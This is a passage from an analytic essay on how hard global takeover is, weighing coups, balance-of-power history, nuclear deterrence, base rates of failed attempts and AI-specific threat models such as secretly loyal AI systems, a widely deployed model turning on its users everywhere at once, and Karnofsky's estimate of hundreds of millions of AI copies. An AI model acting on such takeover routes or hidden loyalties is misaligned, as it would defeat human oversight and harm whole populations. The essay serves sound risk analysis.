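The coup record suggests a reply to the argument from human failure. Police forces and armies treated cartels and terrorist networks as enemies and tried to keep them out, but companies and governments are giving AI systems passwords, money and decisions to make. If outsiders failed because they lacked access, their failures are weak evidence of how an adversary that starts inside would fare.

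*Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent systems will not have to seize anything, because "humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". According to the essay, people already connect the best available AI to whatever can make money or save lives. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would be the best available, so it would probably be running much of the economy already.

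The essay then argues that competition will wear down supervision, because firms that insist on understanding their AI systems will lose to firms that don't. In its example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other does whatever the AI recommends. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money.

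Taking the access back would be slow and costly. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. In a hypothetical example from the same essay, a hospital goes from saving 100 patients a week to 200 after installing AI. Anyone who then proposed removing the AI would seem to be proposing 100 deaths a week.

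The argument about removal is more convincing than the one about competition. The trading example assumes that mistakes are rare and cheap. A firm that checks its trades might outlast a rival that can lose everything on a bad one, and regulators can require every competitor to make the same checks, as they do in aviation. But dependence grows even if nobody behaves recklessly. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar scenario among people who fear extinction, in which humans gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. The MIRI essay leaves aside why an AI's goals would conflict with ours, so it explains how an AI might gain power but not whether the AI would misuse it.

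Access to a system also does not by itself give authority over people, as Sandworm's blackouts in Ukraine showed. An AI would not rule anyone just by running a power grid. A general's access is worth more because soldiers follow his orders. An AI comes closer to a general's position if it assigns staff, approves payments or sends instructions that people carry out without asking who wrote them.

Defenders can also withdraw access. Rulers have long dismissed suspected plotters or posted them far from the capital, and a company can revoke an AI system's passwords in seconds. This may leave the AI with nothing, unless it has copied itself elsewhere, whereas a dismissed officer still has his friends. But revoking access works only if someone notices the problem in time and can accept the consequences, and the MIRI essay argues that both are doubtful. The threat of removal can also provoke the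 move it is meant to prevent. In Capozza's model, waverers who expect the winner to purge the losers act early instead of waiting to see who wins.

Another objection is that every coup has depended on human followers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They are mainly concerned that a few people, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power.

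The report describes three ways AI might enable a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then adopt, and those systems might pass the loyalties on to successors they help build. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The report recommends that developers prohibit their systems from helping with coups, have outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another.

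In the example of the two colonels, suppose that A replaces B's garrison with machines that obey only A. B's beliefs about what A will do no longer matter, because B commands nobody. The outcome in which both back the government disappears, and A can stage a coup whenever he chooses. The need for followers is therefore a strong protection only while armies consist of people. Armies in 2026 still depend on people to fight, supply and repair, so for now the objection holds. If several rival commanders each control their own machines, they face the colonels' problem again.

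Each of the more than 240 successful coups since 1950 also gave insiders control of only one state, and most took place in countries that could not threaten their larger neighbours. Powell told VOA that coups are increasingly limited to the poorest countries. A plotter's access does not extend to other countries, because foreign soldiers are not used to obeying him.

An AI system might not have this limit. If many countries used the same model in their ministries, banks and armies, it would be an insider in all of them at once, which no human has been. The MIRI essay acknowledges that organisations currently use different models for different tasks and that this might continue. Governments also have good reason to keep the systems of countries they distrust out of their armed forces. In that case, each AI would have access to only one state and its allies, as human plotters have had.

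## Why does control of one country not lead to control of all?

Taking over one state gives a ruler one army and one treasury. To control the rest of the world, the ruler has to defeat or win over governments that watched the first conquest and expect to be next. Those governments can arm themselves or ally against the ruler. Political scientists call this balancing, and the coalition against Islamic State did it on a small scale. How hard it is to take over a world of weak institutions depends partly on how reliably governments balance.

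### Why states balance, and why they often don't

Kenneth Waltz, the leading modern advocate of balance-of-power theory, starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. So each state has to watch the others' strength, and when one pulls ahead, the rest build up their own forces or join together. Waltz wrote that "success leads to failure" in international politics, a line Randall Schweller quotes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994).

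Expansion also gets harder as it goes on. An army weakens as it moves away from home because its supplies have to travel farther and it has to leave troops behind to hold what it has taken. About 450,000 of Napoleon's soldiers crossed into Russia in the first weeks of the 1812 invasion, but only about 100,000 reached Moscow. The rest had died, fallen ill, deserted, or stayed behind to guard the roads.

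Balancing can fail because the states that fight bear the losses, while those that stay out also benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five states face an aspiring conqueror and any three of them can stop it. Each state that fights loses 10, and all five gain 30 if the conqueror is stopped. A state that expects three others to fight does better by staying out, since it gains the 30 without losing 10. A state that expects only one other to fight also stays out, because it would lose 10 and the conqueror would still win. Joining makes sense only for a state that expects exactly two others to join.

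Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) lists what states do instead of resisting a conqueror. They keep their distance from the victim, declare neutrality, leave the fighting to others, appease the conqueror, join it or submit. Joining is the most dangerous of these for everyone else, because each new ally strengthens the conqueror and gives the next state more reason to join. Surrenders in Syria spread in a similar way, with each garrison that gave up encouraging the next.

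### Napoleon and Hitler

Napoleon was one of two rulers in modern times who came close to dominating several great powers at once. By early 1812 he governed or controlled most of Europe west of Russia. Austria and Prussia, which he had defeated, sent troops to help him invade Russia. After the invasion failed, Prussia changed sides in early 1813 and Austria followed in August. At Leipzig that October, a coalition of well over 300,000 men beat his army of about 200,000. In March 1814 Russia, Austria, Prussia and Britain each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace, and Britain paid the other three a subsidy. Napoleon abdicated the next month.

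Other countries were slow to unite against Hitler. Britain and France let him take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. In August 1939 the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland with him, and it later sold him grain and oil. By the end of June 1940, Britain was the only great power still fighting Germany. The coalition that defeated him formed largely because Germany and Japan attacked its members. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Japan bombed Pearl Harbor that December. Germany declared war on the United States four days later.

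The table gives rough estimates of each side's resources before and after the turning point. The wartime output figures leave out colonies and occupied countries.

| Date | Aspirant's side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1812 | 75–80 million people in France and its dependent states, plus about 25 million in Austria and Prussia | About 60 million in Russia and Britain |
| Late 1813 | About 44 million in the French Empire, with its dependent states deserting | 85–90 million in Russia, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Sweden |
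| Late 1940 | Germany and Italy produced nearly 1.8 times as much as Britain | Britain, with its empire narrowing the gap |
| 1942 | Germany, Italy and Japan had about 200 million people | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain had about 375 million people and 2.4 times the output |

Napoleon and Hitler each had more resources than the opponents still fighting them, but lost that lead when more great powers joined those opponents. Even at their height, Napoleon dominated about a tenth of the world's people and Hitler less than a fifth.

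Scholars disagree about whether Napoleon's case supports balancing theory. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued in 1996 that it doesn't, because France's rivals had plenty of resources and faced an obvious threat, yet mostly hid from Napoleon or sided with him until Russia had broken his army. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that their analysis starts too late. France had threatened its neighbours since 1792, and Britain led five coalitions against it between 1793 and 1815, paying for much of the fighting. States that sided with France usually did so after France had beaten or bullied them.

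Whiteneck is more convincing about motives, because a defeated state that sends troops to its conqueror hasn't chosen to help it. But his timeline shows how poorly balancing can work. Britain and its allies had more warships, industry and money, and still needed more than twenty years to win.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) guesses that the Axis in 1941 was about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. A gap of that size gives the weaker side about a 15% chance of winning. He also thinks that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910, which suggests that a lead of about thirty years in technology would overcome any coalition.

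No state has had a large enough lead over its rivals to control them all. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to keep secrets better than whole economies do. He reasons that if progress runs ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then. He puts the chance that one project would then be able to take over at 30% or more. To the objection that rivals could form a coalition, he replies that they would find it harder to share research than to trade, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

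### State systems that fell to one power

For a long time, nearly all the evidence for balancing came from Europe after 1500 and from the 20th century. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) gathers studies from elsewhere, covering the Assyrian, Greek, Persian and Roman worlds, ancient India and China, the Americas before and during European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The studies test whether states usually respond to a would-be dominant power by balancing, and whether a rough balance is therefore the normal condition.

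*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) found that one state regularly came to dominate a system of states and stayed dominant. Where no state did, balancing, in which other states arm or ally against the strongest, was often not the reason. But a state can dominate a system in this sense without governing the other states in it. For centuries China was by far the strongest state in East Asia, and Korea and Vietnam sent it tribute while their own kings governed them.

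Daniel Nexon, who reviewed the book with three others in *World Politics*, concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive this evidence. A weak version might, because states do feel pressure to resist a rising power, though that pressure need not produce a balance.

#### Qin

Qin, in western China, is the clearest case of one state conquering all its rivals. Seven major states had fought one another for two centuries before Qin destroyed the other six between 230 and 221 BC. Hui asks why this happened in China and not in Europe, where the early stages looked similar. She argues that theorists have studied the forces that stop conquerors but neglected the methods conquerors use to overcome those forces.

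Qin used deceit to keep its enemies divided. According to a Chinese history written about two centuries later, the Qin minister Zhang Yi offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was roughly 400 metres) if he would break his alliance with Qi. After the king broke it, Zhang Yi said he had promised only six *li*. Chu attacked in anger and lost. The threatened states allied against Qin several times, but the alliances kept collapsing. Qi stood aside while Qin conquered the others one by one, and then surrendered almost without fighting.

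From the 350s BC, Qin also registered its households, taxed them directly and rewarded soldiers with rank and land for killing enemies, so each new province brought more grain and recruits. Hui calls this self-strengthening. European rulers of the 16th and 17th centuries more often hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices, which raised money quickly but weakened the state.

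Qin's conquest is better evidence for the low-bar claim than anything the Taliban or Cortés achieved, because Qin defeated every rival it faced. With patience and a good plan, it beat states that together were stronger than it was but failed to stay united. But these states were all in one region, with shared borders and a shared written culture, and Qin began as one of the largest. It also needed more than a century of preparation. Its empire lasted only until 207 BC, fourteen years after the last conquest, so Qin met only half the definition of decisive power.

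The number of powers may also matter. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, finds that when a system has three great powers, the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. Those two have only each other to persuade, whereas each of Qin's six rivals had five others to whom it could leave the work of resisting Qin.

### Why leading sea powers meet less resistance

Britain in the 19th century and the United States after 1991 were each far ahead of their rivals in naval power and trade, and no grand coalition formed against either. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared alliances over five centuries and found that European great powers often allied against the strongest land power on the continent but much less often against the leading sea power. When the sea power's lead grew, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller. More states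 allied with the sea power than against it.

One explanation for why states balance against land powers more than sea powers is that sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a land power with a large army next door may want its neighbour's territory. This fits the Napoleonic wars, in which Austria and Prussia took British money because Britain had no plans to annex them. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that states did not balance even against leading land powers unless those powers were approaching dominance.

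These findings suggest that someone seeking decisive power through trade, lending and technology might get much further than Napoleon did before others organised against them. But the leading sea powers met little resistance partly because they weren't trying to govern the other great powers. Britain ruled India and much of Africa but never tried to rule France or Russia. If it had, it would probably have met more resistance. No great power has yet managed to hide its intentions until resistance was useless, so the evidence doesn't cover that case.

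### What nuclear weapons add

Before 1945, a state that could not defeat a stronger attacker needed allies. A state with nuclear weapons only needs to be able to destroy some of the attacker's cities in return. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing even one major city to do so. A nuclear-armed state can therefore deter a conqueror on its own, which solves much of the problem that Qin's rivals had.

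Nine states have nuclear weapons, with about 12,000 warheads between them. Anyone trying to rule the world by force would have to prevent almost all retaliation from every nuclear state they didn't control. Suppose a rival has 100 separate launchers and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. States also hide some of their weapons to make this harder. Britain, for example, has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea since 1969.

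Technology might eventually change this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that AI could bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still have to fear its missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down their missiles. Only the second comes close to decisive power. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures. For example, both submarine fleets and missiles can use decoys.

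The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly. Katzke and Futerman argue that if it grew slowly, other states would develop their own systems or attack the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one state a monopoly, by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. This would be balancing at an early stage, directed at a laboratory instead of an army.

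History gives only mixed support for that expectation. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States had also left the Soviet programme alone in the 1940s, when it still had a nuclear monopoly. Leaders who foresee a threat may still accept it rather than start a war to prevent it.

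Nuclear weapons don't protect a state from its own officials. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters cut Gorbachev off from his nuclear controls, so for three days the people who had seized the state held the arsenal that was supposed to defend it. Nuclear weapons can also deter other countries from intervening against a limited conquest. Fear of Russia's arsenal is one reason NATO countries have sent Ukraine weapons but not troops.

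### The arithmetic of ten countries

Suppose that ten independent powers matter and that an adversary has a 50% chance of taking control of each. This is a very generous assumption, since it is roughly the success rate of officers who try to overthrow their own governments. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of taking all ten is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1%. Even with a 90% chance in each country, the adversary would have only about a 35% chance of taking all ten. Control of all ten can therefore be very unlikely even when each country's institutions are weak enough to fail half the time.

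Balancing makes the adversary's odds worse than they would be if each attempt were independent. If the adversary has a 50% chance of taking the first country, but each success alarms the others enough to lower the next chance by five percentage points, it takes all ten about once in three million tries. Conquest can also make further conquest easier, as it did for Qin. If each success instead raises the next chance by five points, the adversary takes all ten about 3% of the time. The two cases differ only in whether the remaining countries respond to each conquest by uniting or by giving in.

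Now suppose that all ten countries share a hidden weakness, and that the adversary has a 20% chance of being able to exploit it and bring down all ten together. The chance that all ten fall is then at least 20%, however strong the countries are in other ways. No country has to be weaker than before. If each has a 37.5% chance of falling when the adversary can't exploit the weakness, its overall chance of falling is still 50% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). But the chance that all ten fall has risen from 0.1% to 20%.

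Decisive global power can be hard to gain even when individual institutions are weak, as long as their failures are independent. The fact that one ministry, power grid or army is badly defended is very weak evidence that all of them could fail at once. Most of the evidence for the claim that global power is easy to gain concerns single institutions.

### What could make countries fail together

Governments have sometimes fallen in groups because they depended on the same thing. In the second half of 1989, communist rule collapsed in Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. All four governments had relied on the threat of Soviet military intervention, and they became vulnerable when Gorbachev made it clear that Soviet troops would not step in. Romania's regime, which relied on its own security forces, also fell that December, so its neighbours' example probably mattered too. Nobody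 planned or achieved a takeover of the whole group, but the speed of the collapse shows that the assumption that governments fall independently can be badly wrong among allies.

Shared software can spread a failure much further. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. An attacker who controlled such an update could do worse, as the SolarWinds intrusion and NotPetya suggest. But the crash largely spared China, where few organisations used CrowdStrike, and technicians elsewhere had most of the machines running again within about ten days. For the ten-country calculation to apply, a flaw would have to open every country's important systems and keep them open long enough for the intruder to turn access into authority, which state hackers haven't done in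 even one country.

Control of a shared supplier gives leverage over many countries at once. Companies in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, so a blockade of the island would hurt nearly every large economy. The harm would build slowly because chips already in use would keep working. That would give the affected states months to organise against a common enemy, so this leverage is better suited to coercion than to a takeover.

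One AI model used everywhere comes closest to the calculation's assumption. Its copies have the same training, so if one would turn against its users under certain conditions, the others probably would too. A human insider, such as a colonel, has no reason to expect counterparts in nine other countries to act on the same day, but identical AI systems might reach the same decision without communicating. Models from different companies could also share a flaw if their developers used similar data and methods. Matthew Barnett and others, however, expect AI systems to compete with one another instead of acting together.

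Copies of a model would also be easier to catch. If engineers in one country found that their copy was deceiving them, every other country would learn something about its own copy. Exposing a disloyal colonel gives other countries no such information about their officers. How much this helps depends on whether governments share what they find and can still run their ministries and armies after switching the model off.

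A few holdouts make it much less likely that every country falls. Suppose that seven of the ten countries use the same model and the other three don't, and that any country the shared weakness doesn't open still has a 50% chance of falling. The chance that all ten fall is then about 2.6%, compared with about 20% if all ten used the same model. If one of the three has nuclear submarines that the model cannot reach, the chance is lower still, because that country can retaliate even after the other nine have fallen.

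## How much does the absence of a global takeover prove?

Nobody has ever ruled the world, but how much that proves depends on how many people have seriously tried. A hundred failures would be strong evidence that the task is extremely hard, but three would be weak evidence, since three failures in a row are common even when one attempt in four succeeds.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Medical researchers have the same problem when a new treatment harms none of its first few patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive an upper limit for such cases. Suppose that each of *n* attempts has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and that the attempts don't affect one another. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly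 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is about 45% after 5 attempts, 14% after 20 and 3% after 100. For more than about 30 attempts, it is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A run of failures sets only an upper limit on the plausible success rate, and the true rate may be far lower. Small samples rule out very little. In Carter and Woolson's example, up to 31% of patients who receive a certain cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If doctors gave seven patients an additional protective treatment and none of them lost any hearing, the doctors could be 90% confident only that the rate was now below 31%.

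*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly they looked and how many patients they studied. Nobody could overlook a world government, so the count of successful takeovers is reliable, but the number of attempts is much harder to establish.

### How far failures should shift a belief

If we can estimate how likely the failures would be under each claim, we can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to believe the low-bar claim, which the upper limit does not show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 20% chance of success if the low-bar claim is true and a 0.1% chance if the high-bar claim is true. The first figure is 20% because the low-bar claim is only that adversaries with an adequate plan and good coordination will succeed, and perhaps one attempt in five has both.

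The probability of five failures in a row is then 0.8^5, or 33%, under the low-bar claim and 99.5% under the high-bar claim. Someone who began by thinking the two claims equally likely should now give the low-bar claim a probability of 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.995), or about 25%. After thirty failures, that probability falls to about 0.1%.

| Failed attempts | Upper limit on the success rate | Probability of the low-bar claim, starting from 50% |
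|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 44% |
| 3 | 63% | 34% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.1% |

The last column depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance of success per attempt, and also on the starting probability. If each attempt had only a 5% chance under the low-bar claim, the claim's probability would be 44% after five failures and 18% after thirty. With the 20% chance, someone who started out 90% sure of the claim would still be about 75% sure after five failures.

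A single failure would count for much more if everyone had agreed beforehand that the plan was adequate.

### What counts as an attempt

None of the 648 terrorist groups in the RAND data ever ruled the world, but almost none of them tried, so their record is weak evidence of how likely an attempt would be to succeed. Counting every group as a failed attempt would put the upper limit on that chance below 0.5%, but the data don't support a limit that low.

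Few of the best-known candidates made a sustained effort, with real resources, to gain decisive power:

| Candidate | Did it try to rule the world? | Count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most terrorist and rebel groups, including the Taliban and HTS | No, they wanted a change of policy, some territory or one country | No |
| Al-Qaeda | It mostly tried to coerce the United States | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Disputed | No |
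| Cartels and gangs | No, most wanted money | No |
| State hacking units | No, they served governments with narrower aims | No |
| Coup plotters | No, they wanted their own state | No |
| Qin, Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso | No, each conquered or controlled one region | No |
| The Mongol Empire | It claimed universal rule but could not reach the Americas | Doubtful |
| Napoleon's France | It sought to dominate Europe and lacked a navy that could beat Britain's | Doubtful |
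| The Communist International | Yes, at least in its early years | Yes |
| Nazi Germany | Probably | Yes |
| Islamic State | Yes | Yes |

Aum is hard to classify because its members' beliefs differed from its rhetoric. *Who shapes global risk*, a review of research on people who might cause a global catastrophe, describes interviews that the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer conducted with members after the subway attack. He concluded that they expected outside powers to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. Kallenborn and Ackerman, by contrast, think Aum's leader wanted to start the war himself. In both accounts, Aum had no plan for governing the world.

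The Communist International, which the Bolsheviks founded in Moscow in 1919, is easier to classify. Its 1920 statutes committed it to creating an international Soviet republic, by armed force if necessary. It had the support of a large state, funded communist parties in dozens of countries, and backed failed uprisings in Germany and Estonia. Under Stalin, it increasingly served Soviet foreign policy instead.

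Historians disagree about whether Hitler had a real plan for the world beyond Europe. Nazi Germany still belongs on the list because it fought most of the great powers at once and would have been very hard to stop if it had won.

The Mongols made the most explicit claim to world rule. In 1246 the Great Khan Güyük ordered the Pope to come in person with the kings of Europe and submit. But the low-bar claim concerns modern institutions, and no 13th-century army could have ruled the whole world, however weak its opponents were.

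A fair count is therefore three clear attempts, or five with the doubtful ones. A success rate as high as 63% is still plausible after three failures, and as high as 45% after five. By either count, the failures alone are weak evidence against the low-bar claim. Only one of the three clear attempts, Islamic State's, was made by the kind of adversary critics usually mean when they cite terrorists and cartels. If only that failure counts, a success rate as high as 95% is plausible.

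### How many groups have had both the means and the will?

Some researchers have tried to identify groups with both the ability and the desire to cause mass harm. Cragin and Daly, in *Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, assessed terrorist groups with a matrix of motivations and capabilities. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argues that a dangerous technology can cause an existential catastrophe only when coupled with a suitable agent, who may act by mistake or on purpose. *Who shapes global risk* reports that Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature for a group with both the motive and the capability to destroy the world and found none.

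The best data concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database of 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which people outside government sought or used such weapons, mostly for ideological reasons. Of these events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. They are known to have killed 546 people, an average of fewer than two per attack or attempt. The true toll is probably higher, because the death count is unknown in 28 cases. Most of the people involved had little chemical or biological skill. Sophisticated biological work was extremely uncommon, and only criminals with inside access managed it.

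Events far outnumber serious groups. Three organisations account for most of the surges in attacks: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, which made that year look exceptionally dangerous.

Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023), in *Breaking taboos*, studied 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and found that few pursued unconventional weapons. They also cite a global database in which only 433 of 181,691 terrorist incidents (0.24%) involved such weapons. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to seek them, which Asal and colleagues interpret as a sign that these groups wanted shock and publicity. If so, even some of the groups that sought unconventional weapons did not want to kill as many people as possible.

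Counts of attacks miss the plots that police stopped, which are the subject of *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, and many that the plotters abandoned. NDU Press (2018) warns that the absence of a clear mass-destruction attack does not mean nobody has tried, and says many of the more than 517 cases recorded by then are believed to have been attempts on that scale. So there have been more attempts at mass harm than the death toll suggests, though nearly all were by people with little chance of success.

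Attempts by weak groups reveal much less than attempts by strong ones. *Who shapes global risk* describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a biological attacker has to complete a chain of steps, from having the idea to testing it, avoiding arrest and spreading the agent worldwide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten steps, and that a small group has a 50% chance of completing each one while a well-funded organisation has a 90% chance. The small group completes all ten about once in a thousand tries, and the organisation about once in three. A hundred small groups would together average about 0.1 successes, fewer than the one organisation. We should therefore expect all hundred to fail, and their failures would be weak evidence of how hard the task is for an adversary with more resources.

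These studies measure the desire to destroy, which is a poor guide to who wants to rule. Torres has proposed asking who would press a button that instantly killed everyone, but a would-be world ruler would refuse because he needs living subjects. Research on dictators is more relevant. In 2020 work summarised in the same review, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that malevolent people in positions of power have caused some of the worst harm in history. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of leaders who wanted to rule the world and had the means to make a serious attempt.

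### Why have so few tried?

A shortage of attempts can itself be evidence. In Capozza's account of coups, plotters weigh their chances before they act, and people who think about ruling the world may do the same. If capable leaders consider trying and decide against it, their judgement is some evidence that the odds are poor, even though they never make an attempt that fails.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 governments and armed groups since 1900 had the resources for a serious attempt. If one in five would try when the bar is low, we would expect about ten attempts. If only one in twenty would try when the bar is high, we would expect two or three. Three attempts are about 50 times as likely if the bar is high as if it is low. Their failures favour a high bar by only about two to one, using the earlier success rates of 20% for a low bar and 0.1% for a high one. In this example,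 the leaders who never tried provide much stronger evidence than those who tried and failed.

The example works only if better odds would have led more people to try. Most leaders may have no interest in governing distant countries, however easy it would be to conquer them. The same few would then try whether the odds were good or bad, so the small number of attempts would not be evidence about the odds. Grace's point about cost raises a related difficulty. A leader may be fairly confident of winning and still not go to war because it would ruin his country. His restraint would be evidence that pursuing world power does great damage, but a good plan could still be enough to win it.

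Leaders can also misjudge the odds. Professional analysts failed to foresee how quickly Kabul and Damascus would fall. No one has ever conquered the world, so leaders have no precedent to learn from. If they generally overestimate how strong other countries' institutions are, they may miss opportunities.

The leaders who act are probably the ones who overrate their chances. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union expecting to win within months. A more careful adversary might have waited for a better moment or given up the idea, so the few attempts on record may understate what a careful planner could achieve. Kallenborn and Ackerman similarly argue that failed attempts to destroy humanity are a biased sample, because a successful one might look different.

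### When winners become governments

Violent groups that win usually stop being called violent groups. Small Wars Journal (2025) notes that many anti-colonial fighters gained recognition as "freedom fighters". Menachem Begin led the Irgun, a Jewish underground group that bombed the British headquarters in Jerusalem in 1946, and became prime minister of Israel in 1977. Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, is a recent example.

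This can badly distort a success rate. Suppose that 100 groups fight for control of their countries and 20 win. A later list of terrorist and rebel groups that leaves out those now governing would contain 80 groups and no victories. The formula would then give an upper limit of under 4%, although the true rate was 20%. The RAND data avoid the worst of this problem because they include groups that ended in victory.

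The same change of label cannot hide a successful global takeover. People would call the winner a world government, but they would know that it ruled them, so the count of zero global takeovers is reliable.

The relabelling matters more for the list of people who failed. In early 1917 the Bolsheviks were an outlawed party, usually estimated to have had about 24,000 members. They took power in Russia that November and founded the Communist International less than two years later. The authorities banned the Nazi party after it tried to seize power in Munich in 1923, but ten years later Hitler was chancellor. An early list of violent outsiders would have included both parties, but most people now remember them as governments.

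All three clear attempts therefore began with outlawed groups that later governed territory. A few outsiders have gained control of a great power and then fought or worked for much more. This weakens the argument from the failures of cartels and terrorist networks, because that argument considers only groups that remained outlaws and so leaves out the outsiders who did best. It does less to weaken the low-bar claim, since the Bolsheviks and the Nazis failed to rule the world even with a great power's army and treasury.

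### Would anyone be here to notice?

If a supervolcano had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had made a more extreme version of this argument in 2005. They argued that even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 1,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a place that had escaped.

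A dictator who conquered the world would want subjects, so people would still be alive after a takeover, and most would know who governed them. The absence of a world ruler is therefore evidence about how hard it is to become one, whereas it would be almost no evidence if takeovers left nobody to observe them. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a thought experiment in which Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her, and learns that Earth has had no fatal eruptions. Her existence never depended on what happened on Earth, so she can treat its history as ordinary evidence. People asking why nobody rules the world are in a similar position, because they could have existed whether or not someone had taken over.

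Thomas thinks that the shadow makes no difference to risk estimates, even for extinction. Suppose that the chance of extinction per century is either 50% or 1%, and that people have survived ten centuries. Survivors will find no extinction in their past whichever figure is right, so they learn nothing new by checking the historical record. But their survival favours the lower risk by roughly 900 to 1, because it had a probability of about 90% if the risk was 1% and about 0.1% if it was 50%. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on what survivors can't learn from the record and neglect the evidence that survival provides.

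The dispute is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way. It hardly affects the evidence from the absence of global dictatorships, although a world regime might have kept its subjects ignorant of how it came to power, or left fewer people alive to ask. It does affect scenarios such as the Google Borg, in which the adversary makes the Earth uninhabitable, because no one would survive to record a successful attack.

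## Would greater numbers and better coordination have been enough?

People made every attempt on record, so their failures may be weak evidence about an adversary that can copy itself. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay in Cold Takes argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He uses "defeat" to mean that everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". If he is right, terrorist networks and cartels failed because they were too small and too divided.

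### Karnofsky's calculation

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computing, but running a copy of it afterwards takes much less. Karnofsky asked how many copies a developer could run with the computing power that had trained the first AI able to do anything a person can do by working remotely. He based his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated the computing such a system would need partly from comparisons with the human brain, and he assumed that the system would appear around 2036. The steps are:

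1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetical operation by a computer).
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
3. The computing used for training would therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 300 million years.
5. The developer could instead run about 300 million copies for one year.

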